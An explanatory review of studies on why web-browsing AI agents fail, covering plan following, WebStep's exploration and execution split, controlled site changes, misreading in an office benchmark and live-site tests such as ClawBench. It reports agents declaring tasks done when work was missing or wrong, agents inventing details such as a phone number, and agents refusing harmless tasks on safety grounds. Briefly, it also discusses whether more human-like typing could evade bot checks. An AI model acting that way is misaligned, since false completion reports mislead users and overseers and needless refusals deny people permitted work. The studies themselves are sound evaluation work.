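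The plans that GPT-5 nano wrote for itself support this conclusion. Some were in plain English and others in PDDL, a formal planning language that specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes. With its own PDDL plans, the agent did only slightly worse than with human ones. Its plans rarely left out a human subgoal (2.2% of the time in PDDL and 4.2% in English). They more often added steps, and 15.4% of the PDDL steps and 29.4% of the English ones matched nothing in the human plan.

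Still, a plan with three subgoals leaves the agent a lot to work out. One subgoal is to set a car search to Audis made between 1992 and 2015, but the agent has to find the year filter and decide what to do if the menu starts at 2000. Execution in this study therefore includes a good deal of small-scale planning. The three models are also small and date from 2025, and larger models may fail for different reasons.

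The checker is good enough to show roughly how often agents complete their plans, but it is less reliable at showing where a particular run failed. It agreed with people on 41 of 50 sampled verdicts, or 82%. If its errors are independent, all three verdicts in an average plan would be right only about 55% of the time. When the checker wrongly passes a subgoal, the failure also appears later than it happened. For example, if it accepts a search for the wrong park, the agent starts the next subgoal on the wrong page, and the failure is recorded at the ticket store.

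### A second plan

When a subgoal keeps failing, the agent may revise its plan once. If the model judges that the old plan can be saved, it continues from the last completed subgoal. Otherwise, it writes a new one. Aghzal and colleagues report that this replanning substantially raised both subgoal completion and task success for GPT-5 nano, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little.

The improvement suggests that some subgoals failed because they didn't suit the site, which the agent could find out only by trying them. In the Great Escape task, for example, the agent's PDDL plan was to open the deals section and then select the park. The agent tried three times to choose the park from a drop-down menu and failed each time. Better clicking might have worked, but so might a plan that avoided the menu. Replanning also gives the agent more attempts, however, so some of the improvement may come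 from trying again.

Oddly, the revised plans resembled the human ones less than the original plans did. The share of human subgoals missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of this rise may be an artefact. When replanning, the model is instructed to list only the remaining steps if it keeps the old plan, so a comparison with the full human plan would count the completed steps as missing.

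### How the action format changes the errors

The way an agent states its actions affects which errors it makes. Aghzal and colleagues compared three formats:

| Format | What the model does | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full action | Writes out the action and its target | 34% |
| Numbered list | Picks one of the actions available on the page | 2% |
| Expanded | Can also search Google or open an address directly | 3% |

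An invalid action is one whose target doesn't exist on the page. The numbered list nearly eliminates these errors, but an unsure agent using it tends to pick an arbitrary item. With the expanded format, an unsure agent often searches Google or guesses an address. Of the addresses that GPT-5 nano opened directly, 32% led to pages that didn't exist, and 16.7% of all its actions were outside the website it was supposed to use. A developer who counted only invalid actions would think that either format had solved most of the problem.

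About 34% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10.4% of its failures it repeated the same action more than three times. Some of the actions that changed nothing may be harmless, since saving a note or giving the final answer doesn't change the page.

Most failed runs with human plans must have gone wrong through valid actions that didn't achieve the subgoal, because invalid actions were too rare to explain them. These runs used the expanded format and averaged about seven actions. At a rate of 3% per action, only about one run in five would contain an invalid action, but more than three in five failed. In one failed run, the agent had to filter job listings for the safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices.

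### Leaving the human route and coming back

Another approach lets the agent choose its own route and compares that route with a person's. For *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) completed 794 of the 812 WebArena tasks themselves and wrote down every step. They then ran two agents based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. One was WebArena's own agent, which chose one action at a time. The other wrote a complete plan before it started and kept that plan in its prompt.

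An agent deviates when an LLM judge decides that its action doesn't match the person's current step. It recovers when a later action matches one of the person's upcoming steps. For example, a person looking for smartphones clicks "Products", then "Electronics", then the smartphone filter. If the agent clicks "About Us" first, it has deviated, and if it then clicks "Products", it has recovered.

| | One action at a time | Full plan in advance |
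|---|---|---|
| Deviations followed by recovery | 36% | 31% |
| Actions identical to the previous one | 21% | 19% |
| Human steps matched | 82% | 58% |
| Human steps matched, successful runs only | 89% | 63% |
| Average steps per run (people: 7.9) | 15.0 | 20.2 |

A deviation from the human steps isn't necessarily a mistake, so the recovery rates don't mean that about two thirds of mistakes were fatal. Even scrolling down counts as a deviation if the person didn't scroll. The agent that planned ahead missed 37% of the human steps in the runs where it succeeded, so it often reached the goal by another route, and the measure can count such a run as never having recovered.

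Shahnovsky and Dror note that the agents' recovery rates are close to their overall success rates, reported as 38.4% and 36.3%, and suggest that recovery tends to lead to success. But in their table for the five individual sites, neither agent's success rate exceeds 13% on any site, so its overall average can't exceed 13% either. Until someone resolves this inconsistency, the similarity between the recovery and success rates is not evidence that the two are linked.

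The comparison is more useful for individual runs. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The person saw that the map wasn't set to walking and changed it. The plan written in advance left this step out, presumably because the model couldn't know the default setting before seeing the form. An agent that followed the plan exactly would get a driving time for the walk because of an error made before its first click.

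### Recording the state of the site

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, avoided both human routes and LLM judges by building websites that record what the agent did. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten sites, including a shop, an email program and a question-and-answer site. In one task, the agent has to find a message from Finley Clark and react with a fire emoji. One agent never found the message, while another found it but added the wrong emoji. Both scored zero for the task, but WebStep's records show how their failures differed.

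Each site runs on a formal model that determines everything relevant to the task. When the agent sets a filter, the model computes the new state and renders the page from it. The state consists of the agent's position in the interface, such as the current page, search and filters, and the facts the site has revealed so far about each item. The record contains only meaningful actions, such as a search, each of which may take several clicks and keystrokes, so a click that misses its target isn't recorded.

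A program generates the tasks from templates, such as finding a bag that costs at most $300 and has a rating of at least 3.5, then adding it to the cart. Exactly one item meets all the requirements. Many tasks include look-alikes with the same title, price and category as the right item. They differ only in a detail on the item's page, such as the seller, so the agent has to open the page to tell them apart.

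Chung and colleagues divide each run at the moment when the agent first acts on an item, for example by adding it to the cart. Exploration succeeds if the last item page the agent opened before that action was the right one. Execution success is the share of runs with successful exploration that go on to complete the task. The two rates therefore multiply to give approximately the task success rate:

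$$P(\text{task success}) \approx P(\text{exploration}) \times P(\text{execution}).$$

For Fara-7B, a small model trained to operate computers, this gives 0.473 × 0.750 = 0.355, compared with an actual success rate of 35.7%.

| Agent | Exploration success | Execution success | Product | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.0% | 34.4% |
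| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| Anthropic's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The actual rate is slightly higher for most agents because a run can succeed even after its exploration is scored as a failure. For example, an agent might open the right bag, look at another, and then add the first to the cart from the results page.

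All six agents lost more runs in exploration than in execution. Out of 100 runs, Fara failed to settle on the right item in about 53 and lost another 12 after finding it. For the Claude agent, the figures were 9 and 6. Look-alikes widened the gap between strong and weak agents. When the number of look-alikes rose from one to three, the OpenAI and Claude agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the other four lost between 26% and 49%.

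### Three agents with almost the same score

Fara, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS all completed 34–37% of tasks, but they worked differently. Fara took the fewest actions (18.9 per run) and saw the smallest share of the relevant facts (76.4%). UI-TARS took 35.0 actions per run and saw 80.3% of the facts. UI-TARS found the right item 5.9 points more often than GUI-Owl, but was 4.7 points less likely to complete the task afterwards.

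Chung and colleagues describe UI-TARS as strong in exploration and weak in execution. The weakness in execution is uncertain, because the execution rates for UI-TARS and GUI-Owl come from different sets of tasks. Suppose UI-TARS found the right item in every task where GUI-Owl did, and completed those tasks equally often. Its lower execution rate would then come entirely from the tasks where only UI-TARS found the item. A completion rate of about 40% on those tasks would produce the whole gap, and that rate is plausible if they were harder. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both found the item would settle the question.

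WebStep also sorts an agent's recorded actions into searching, filtering, navigating, inspecting (opening an item's page) and committing (performing the final action). For each task, a program works out a shortest route to the goal, and the agent gets credit for each kind of action the route requires if it uses that kind at least once. On the question-and-answer site, the Claude agent scored 30.0 points higher than OpenAI's on navigating but 6.7 points lower on inspecting.

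Chung and colleagues suggest training the Claude agent on more examples of inspecting. That may be premature, because the measure shows only whether the agent used a skill, and the program's route, like a recorded one, isn't the only valid one. A developer should first check whether the runs without inspection failed.

### The last state that two runs share

Because WebStep records exact states, a program can line up a failed run with a successful run on the same task and find the last state that both visited. After that state, the two runs never meet again. Chung and colleagues sort these departures by what each run did next. Applied to the laptop order, the categories look like this:

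| Type | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong branch | Opens the M3 laptop from the results | Opens the M3 Pro laptop |
| Premature commit | Checks the seller first | Adds the laptop to the cart at once |
| Delayed commit | Adds the right laptop to the cart | Goes back to look at more laptops |

When a run took a wrong branch, the agent's first wrong action was most often to open an item's page (33–79% of cases, depending on the agent). GUI-Owl's first wrong action was to set a filter in 31% of cases, while Fara and UI-TARS each started another search in about 30%.

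Agents that committed too early had mostly skipped inspecting items or navigating to other pages. The three small agents had skipped a search in 10–16% of these cases, compared with 1–3% for the OpenAI and Claude agents. Among agents that committed too late, Fara and GUI-Owl spent 48% of their extra actions navigating, whereas OpenAI's agent spent 64% opening items and 32% searching. The OpenAI agent was apparently still gathering evidence, so it may need a better rule for deciding when it has enough. Such a rule would help less with an agent that can't find its way around the site.

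This method comes closest to locating the moment a run fails, but it can still place the failure too late. The site's state includes the facts the page has shown, but not how the agent interpreted them. An agent may misread a laptop's chip on the results page, compare several other laptops, and act on the mistake five actions later. The failed run would diverge from the successful one only at that last click, well after the error. The divergence may also have been harmless, if the agent could still have reached the goal from there and failed for another reason. The comparison requires at least one successful run, so it can't be used on tasks that every agent fails.

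The sites are also tidier than real ones. They load immediately, and their items come from a program rather than real sellers. We can therefore learn little from the results about runs that agents lose because a page was slow or a menu didn't respond.

### Changing the site and running the task again

Researchers can add such problems deliberately. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each of 519 tasks twice on copies of sites such as Gmail, Amazon and Booking.com, once normally and once after changing the site, with the same instruction and conditions for success. At the end of each run, a program checked the site's data and passed the run only if the agent had made every required change and no others.

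*PrimBench*, the project page for what appears to be an earlier version of this benchmark, describes a task in which the agent has to star an email, but the site returns a temporary error on the first two attempts. The agent has to keep trying to succeed, so one that clicks once and reports that it has finished will fail. If an agent passes the normal version but fails this one, the failure probably comes from how it handled the error.

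Yin and colleagues label each change with the main ability an agent needs to handle it. The drops below are averages over six agents that received the page as text. These agents were based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Main ability | Example of a change | Average drop in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | An attempt fails and the agent needs another way | 33 |
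| Verification | The site reports "Saved" but saves nothing | 33 |
| Grounding | Near-identical products appear in the list | 26 |
| Planning | Something the task requires is missing at first | 16 |
| Tracking state | A list changes order | 14 |
| Patience | The site responds slowly | 10 |
| Exploration | The usual button is hidden | 7 |

The changes lowered the pass rate by an average of 22.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.1% to 44.5%, and the drops for the other five models ranged from 17.9 to 26.2 points. Chance variation between runs is too small to explain these losses. In three repeated tests on 140 tasks, the average drop was 27.1 points for Opus 4.7 and 27.6 for Sonnet 4.6, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.5.

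People coped better on the same 140 tasks. Their pass rate fell by 10.0 points on the first attempt, from 76.4% to 66.4%, and by 5.7 points when they repeated the task immediately, so most of the changed tasks were still feasible. Different people did the normal and changed versions of each task, so practice on one couldn't help with the other.

Agents already did worst on exploration tasks before the change, so their scores had less room to fall. The small drop therefore doesn't show that they are good at exploration. The changes labelled "exploration" still made agents fail an average of 33.7% of the tasks they had passed on the normal site.

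### What a paired test can attribute

A paired test shows that a change caused a loss, but the change's label may not identify the ability the agent lacked. About 40% of the changes combine two or three mechanisms. In one task, the agent has to add the cheapest electronics item, a $7.99 cable, to the cart. The changed site has three more cables at the same price, and the first two attempts to add any item fail even though the site reports success. Yin and colleagues label this "grounding" because they consider telling the cables apart the main difficulty. But the instruction specifies only the cheapest item, so the agent has no reason to prefer the original cable, the only one the grader accepts.

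Their comparison suggests that the false confirmations cause most of the drop in pass rate. Changes that only added look-alikes lowered the pass rate by 4.8 points. Those that only caused requests to fail silently lowered it by 51.5 points, and those that did both lowered it by 57.1. The three groups contain different tasks, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but a difference of more than 45 points is hard to dismiss. The 26-point drop for grounding probably reflects unsaved changes as well as confusion between similar items.

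In one pair of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item bought from the shop. It succeeded on the normal site, but on the changed site it submitted the return, received a false confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5 without looking at the order's status. The label for this change is "backtracking", although the agent failed because it didn't check the result.

Yin and colleagues also sorted failed runs by how they ended. For the six text-based agents, 75% of the classified failures were "belief failures", in which the agent declared itself finished although a required change was missing. In another 18%, the agent made every required change but also altered something it shouldn't have. The remaining 7% ended without the agent declaring itself finished, mostly after it repeated an action.

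The 75% describes how runs ended, so it doesn't show where the errors occurred. An agent that orders the wrong laptop at step 3 and then reports success counts as a belief failure, even if it checked carefully that the order went through. The 75% is therefore not the share of runs that agents lost by failing to check their work. It does show that more steps would rarely have helped these agents, because they had already chosen to stop.

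The types of failure also depended on the page format. Action failures, such as repeating the same click, made up 3.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's classified failures when it worked from page text and 71.8% when it worked from screenshots alone. With screenshots alone, its pass rate on the normal sites was only 28.1%. A finding that the model "fails at verification" or "fails at clicking" therefore applies only to the page format used in the test.

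The drops also don't predict how often agents will fail on real websites. False confirmations made up 504 of the 3,114 runs on changed sites, but they are probably rarer in practice, because a shop that regularly confirmed orders without recording them would lose its customers. To estimate losses in actual use, a developer would need to know how common each problem is as well as how much damage it does.

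### Two meanings of "execution"

Aghzal and colleagues blame execution for most failures, while every agent in WebStep lost more runs in exploration. The findings are compatible because the two studies use "execution" differently. In the human-plan experiment it covers everything the agent does on the page to achieve a subgoal, including searching, filtering and opening items. In WebStep it covers only what happens after the agent has settled on the right item. The same errors in the laptop order would therefore fall into different categories:

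| Error | Human-plan experiment | WebStep |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's click misses the right laptop's link, and it never opens the page | Execution | Exploration |
| The agent opens the M3 Pro model and adds it to the cart | Execution | Exploration |
| The agent opens the right laptop but never adds it to the cart | Execution | Execution |
| The agent's own plan omits the delivery date, and it chooses the wrong seller | Planning | Exploration |

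Neither category separates a bad decision about which page to open from a failed attempt to open the right one. Giving WebStep's agents a human plan would help, because it would rule out a missing subgoal as the reason an agent chose the wrong item. Logging the clicks that had no effect would then show how many of the remaining failures were mechanical.

WebStep's results suggest starting with exploration for the three small agents. They find the right item in fewer than half of the runs, so even perfect execution would leave them below 50% task success. For the Claude agent, perfect execution would raise success from 85.3% to about 91%, and perfect exploration would raise it to about 94% if execution stayed at 93.7%. The 94% estimate is probably too high, because the additional runs that reached the right item would be on the tasks where the agent had struggled most to find it.

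## Failures that are not wrong actions

Even a log of every click would not explain some failures. An agent can press every button it intends to and still enter the wrong number because it misread the screen. It can also report a task as finished when part of it is missing or wrong. The site may also recognize the agent as a bot and block it. A single-action test doesn't reveal these problems, because the tester supplies the value to type, checks the result and chooses a page that admits automated visitors.

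### Perfect clicks and misread pages

The office benchmark from Artificial Analysis comes close to isolating misreading. Its 52 tasks use the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In each one, the agent gets a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder, which it edits and saves. It works only from screenshots, with no direct access to the files. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. The agent usually gets 120 turns, or 170 if it has to deliver a second file.

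An example on the project's page has a small table of supplies. The agent has to fill in the total for June, which is 130 + 52 + 18 = 200, and save the file. If it reads the 52 as 62, it will enter 210. It will have clicked the right cell, typed what it meant to type and saved the file, but the total will be wrong.

Artificial Analysis audited the points lost by seven models and found that reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lose no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Terra, Opus and GPT-6 Astra score 98%, and Sol scores 97%.

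The leading models lost most of their points on two tasks that require following a drawn line. Opus lost all of its missing points there, Astra more than 90%, and Terra and Sol more than 80% each. Opus's 2% loss over 52 tasks is about one task's worth of points, so it earned about half the credit on those two tasks and full credit on the other 50. At this level, "misreading" therefore probably means losing track of a line more often than mistaking one digit for another. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, such as reworking a task until a model failed it, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models' browser skills.

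The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher when they could run code on the files instead of using a browser, and the cost of an attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus. A program that opens a spreadsheet gets the exact value of every cell, so we would expect a small gain if reading the screen was the main remaining difficulty. The gain doesn't prove this, because the models also edited the files in a different way.

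### Finding the page without finding the answer

*WebRetriever* measures the difference between reaching a page and getting the right information from it. Its 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites come in three versions. In the first, the agent only has to reach the right page. In the second, it also gets a manual for the site. In the third, it has to find the page and return an exact answer from its text, documents or charts.

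Six agents, graded by people, averaged 21.1% on the first version, 29.2% with a manual and 11.8% when they had to extract the answer. These averages come from different sets of tasks, although the first two sets overlap. The researchers also tested two of the agents on the same tasks with only one condition changed, which gives better evidence.

| Change, on the same tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 |
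|---|---|---|
| Manual added | 40.9% → 49.2% | 31.3% → 39.7% |
| Manual taken away | 50.1% → 41.4% | 40.1% → 31.9% |
| Exact answer also required | 43% → 21% | 34% → 16% |

Both agents answered correctly in just under half of the runs that reached the right page, assuming an agent can't answer correctly without reaching it. A navigation test would have counted every run that reached the page as a success. Some of the wrong answers may have come from combining correct figures badly rather than from misreading them. The last row covers only 100 tasks and models from 2025, so the share could well be different for current agents.

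The manuals raised success by about eight points, less than one might expect given how the researchers made them. Agents attempted the target tasks, people corrected and tidied their routes, and a language model turned the routes into instructions. Even with instructions based on correct solutions, the better agent failed about half the tasks. Either unfamiliarity with the site was a minor cause of failure, or the agents often couldn't apply the instructions. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

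### Failures the agent doesn't notice

An agent that misreads a number usually has no reason to think anything went wrong. The prompt in the office benchmark told agents to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the finished attempts, 400 lost points, and in 349 of those (87%) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The user would have to check the file to find the mistake.

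Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-E*, split failures by whether the agent reported them. They ran their agent, based on GPT-4 Turbo, on the 643 WebVoyager tasks, and five people graded the runs. A failure was "self-aware" if the agent's final message acknowledged it, and "oblivious" if the agent gave a wrong answer or did the wrong thing without acknowledging it. The agent completed 73.1% of the tasks, with self-aware failures on 14.1% and oblivious failures on 12.8%.

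By that count, about 48% of failures went unnoticed in 2024, compared with 87% in the office benchmark. Abuelsaad and colleagues counted tasks that failed as a whole, while Artificial Analysis counted every finished attempt that lost any points and left out attempts that never finished. Because of this difference, the higher figure doesn't show that agents have become worse at judging their own work.

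The mix of failures has probably changed too. Agent-E usually detected technical obstacles, such as a button it couldn't operate, text inside an image or a site that blocked automated visitors. It usually didn't detect that it had overlooked a user requirement, or that Google Flights had reset a date entered in the wrong format. As agents overcome technical obstacles, most remaining failures will be ones they don't detect, so the undetected share can rise while the total number of failures falls.

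The share of success reports that are wrong matters more to a user. The last column of the table gives this share for Agent-E, assuming that the agent reported every real success as a success.

| Site | Success | Noticed failures | Unnoticed failures | Wrong when reported as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 27.3% | 4.5% | 68.2% | 71% |
| Google Flights | 35.7% | 57.1% | 7.1% | 17% |
| All 15 sites | 73.1% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 15% |

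Agent-E failed most of its tasks on both travel sites. On Google Flights it usually reported the failure, so the user could have taken over. On Booking.com, a user who trusted its reports would have been misled roughly seven times out of ten. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 40 to 46 tasks per site.

Running a task again exposes some unnoticed errors. For four models in the office benchmark, including Terra and Haiku 5.5, 29–54% of losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt, and Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much. But the other 46–71% were on items the model got right at least once, so comparing several attempts would reveal many of those errors. That would cost several times as much, and the user would still have to work out which attempt was right.

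### Everyday tasks on live sites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 153 tasks that end in an order, a booking or an application, across 144 live websites. A person first did each task and identified the network request that would make it final, such as the one the browser sends when the user clicks "Place order". The agent works on the real site until it triggers that request, which a program records and blocks to avoid placing a real order.

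The agent gets an invented person's details and résumé, an email account for sign-ups and a fake credit card. Its instructions let it act without asking for confirmation. It has 30 minutes and no step limit, but the program stops a run after five minutes without an action. People needed a median of about four and a half minutes per task. An LLM judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the agent's run with a human's, looks at the blocked request if there is one, and passes or fails the run.

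| Model | Success | Reached 30 minutes without passing | Median browser calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 17.0% | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 5.2% | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 48.4% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 10.5% | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 35.3% | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 3.9% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 7.2% | 16 |

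Sixty-eight of the tasks (44%) were not completed by any model. GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence of how well it can operate these sites. Its median number of network requests was zero, so in at least half of its runs the browser apparently never loaded a page. Zhang and colleagues mention that agents sometimes refused harmless tasks with real consequences on safety grounds, which may partly explain this.

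The judge agreed with people on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The GPT-5.4 figure is worse than it looks, because a judge that failed every run would have agreed with people 91.5% of the time. People passed 13 of GPT-5.4's runs, the judge passed 10, and they disagreed about 23, so they passed none of the same runs. For Sonnet, people also passed 47 of the 51 runs that the judge passed, which makes the judge's score for Sonnet much more trustworthy.

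The blocked requests also confirm fewer successes than the design suggests. The success rates in the table work out to 215 passes in total, but only 111 of the 1,224 runs triggered the block. At least 104 passes therefore depend only on the judge's reading of the run. The grading rules allow some of these, since an agent can pass if it did everything correctly until the site demanded phone verification.

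A newer version of TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* checks the final request and its contents separately. Its leaderboard covers 130 tasks on 63 platforms and lists one model, owl-alpha. Owl-alpha sent the right kind of final request in 63 tasks (48.5%), but the contents were correct in only 24 (18.5%). Checking only for the right kind of request would have more than doubled the score. The tasks and the judge differ from those in the paper, so the 18.5% doesn't show that owl-alpha is weaker than Sonnet 4.6.

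### When the site keeps the agent out

To find out why the best agent failed, Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and labelled the causes.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| A bot check blocked the agent | 8 |
| The run ended before the final submission | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| It chose the wrong product | 4 |
| It looped on a page that kept changing | 3 |
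| It invented a detail, such as a phone number | 2 |

The counts add up to 29 rather than 26 because some runs have more than one label. Bot checks are the most common cause, but with so few runs, their true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%.

The grading rules count an unsolved CAPTCHA as a failure, which is reasonable from the user's point of view because the order doesn't go through. But a developer would need to address it differently from a wrong click, for example by having the agent ask the user to clear the check. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agents are easy to distinguish from people. The agents left 3–16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with 191–271 for people, and produced no mouse movements. The study didn't test whether more human-like typing would have got them past the checks.

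A block can also lead to errors that look like bad navigation. GLM-5 had to apply for a one-bedroom apartment in Toronto on the property site Zillow, which required it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. The agent tried holding the button, correctly identified the obstacle and then tried simulated touches. When nothing worked, it went to another rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and stopped. Someone who looked only at the last few actions would conclude that the agent failed because it went to the wrong site, but the cause was the block on Zillow's first page.

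Some of the other labels are less certain. Zhang and colleagues' main example of an agent that stops short of the last step is an order from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam. Sonnet put the right products in the cart and was typing the street address when the run ended, after 173 seconds. They describe this as a failure to commit to the purchase, but the test itself most likely cut the agent off. The checkout page had sent a background request with the address still blank, and the test's program, which ends a run when it catches a final request, had matched it to the final order. The agent was also well short of both time limits. If the same thing happened in other runs, the count of seven overstates how often Sonnet stopped short, and some of owl-alpha's incorrect submissions may have the same cause.

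One of the four "wrong products" is also doubtful. The task was to order a Big Mac and one 20-piece box of McNuggets from the delivery service DoorDash. Sonnet added a 20-piece item, and the judge objected that the person had ordered two boxes of ten. Sonnet's choice fits the instruction better. Failing the run was still correct, because Sonnet never selected the fastest delivery or submitted a valid order. Zhang and colleagues present the run as a false completion, but Sonnet's statement that both items were correct referred to the cart, and Sonnet then went on to the checkout.

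### How 98% and 33% can both be right

The office benchmark and ClawBench both test whole tasks in a browser, but almost everything else about them differs.

| | Office benchmark | ClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Web versions of three Office programs | 144 live websites |
| Access | Files waiting in a OneDrive folder | Logins, sign-ups and bot checks |
| Goal | A correctly edited file | A submitted order, booking or application |
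| Grader | A program, with partial credit | An LLM judge, pass or fail |
| Best models | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Limits | Usually 120 turns, and two hours | 30 minutes, or five without an action |

Differences in grading explain almost none of the gap. Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 50 of the 52 office tasks, so pass-or-fail scoring would still give it at least 96%. On ClawBench, using human graders instead of the judge would raise Sonnet 4.6's score only from 33.3% to 34.6%.

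The 30-minute limit accounts for at most 17 points of the lost score, because 17% of Sonnet's runs reached it without passing. If all of those runs had eventually succeeded, the score would be about 50%. The rule that ends idle runs may account for a few more points.

Access problems could matter more, but the evidence is rough. Bot checks and logins together account for up to 13 of the 26 failures that Zhang and colleagues examined. If the same share held for all of Sonnet's failures, and if every blocked run would otherwise have succeeded, the score would be about 67%. This estimate is generous, because an agent that gets past a login can still order the wrong thing, yet it still leaves a gap of about 30 points.

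These results can't separate the effects of the model, the sites and the type of task, because *ClawBench* tested none of the models that scored 98% on the office tasks. There is some evidence that the model matters. On MyPCBench, where the agent works in imitation apps with the accounts already logged in, Sonnet 4.6 fully completed only 39.1% of tasks, so its low score on ClawBench may not be due to unusually difficult websites. The best agents of December 2026 would probably do better on ClawBench than Sonnet 4.6 did, though bot checks may still stop them. Running one of them on the same 153 tasks would show how much of the gap came from the older model, and running it again with a person clearing the logins and bot checks would show how much came from access.
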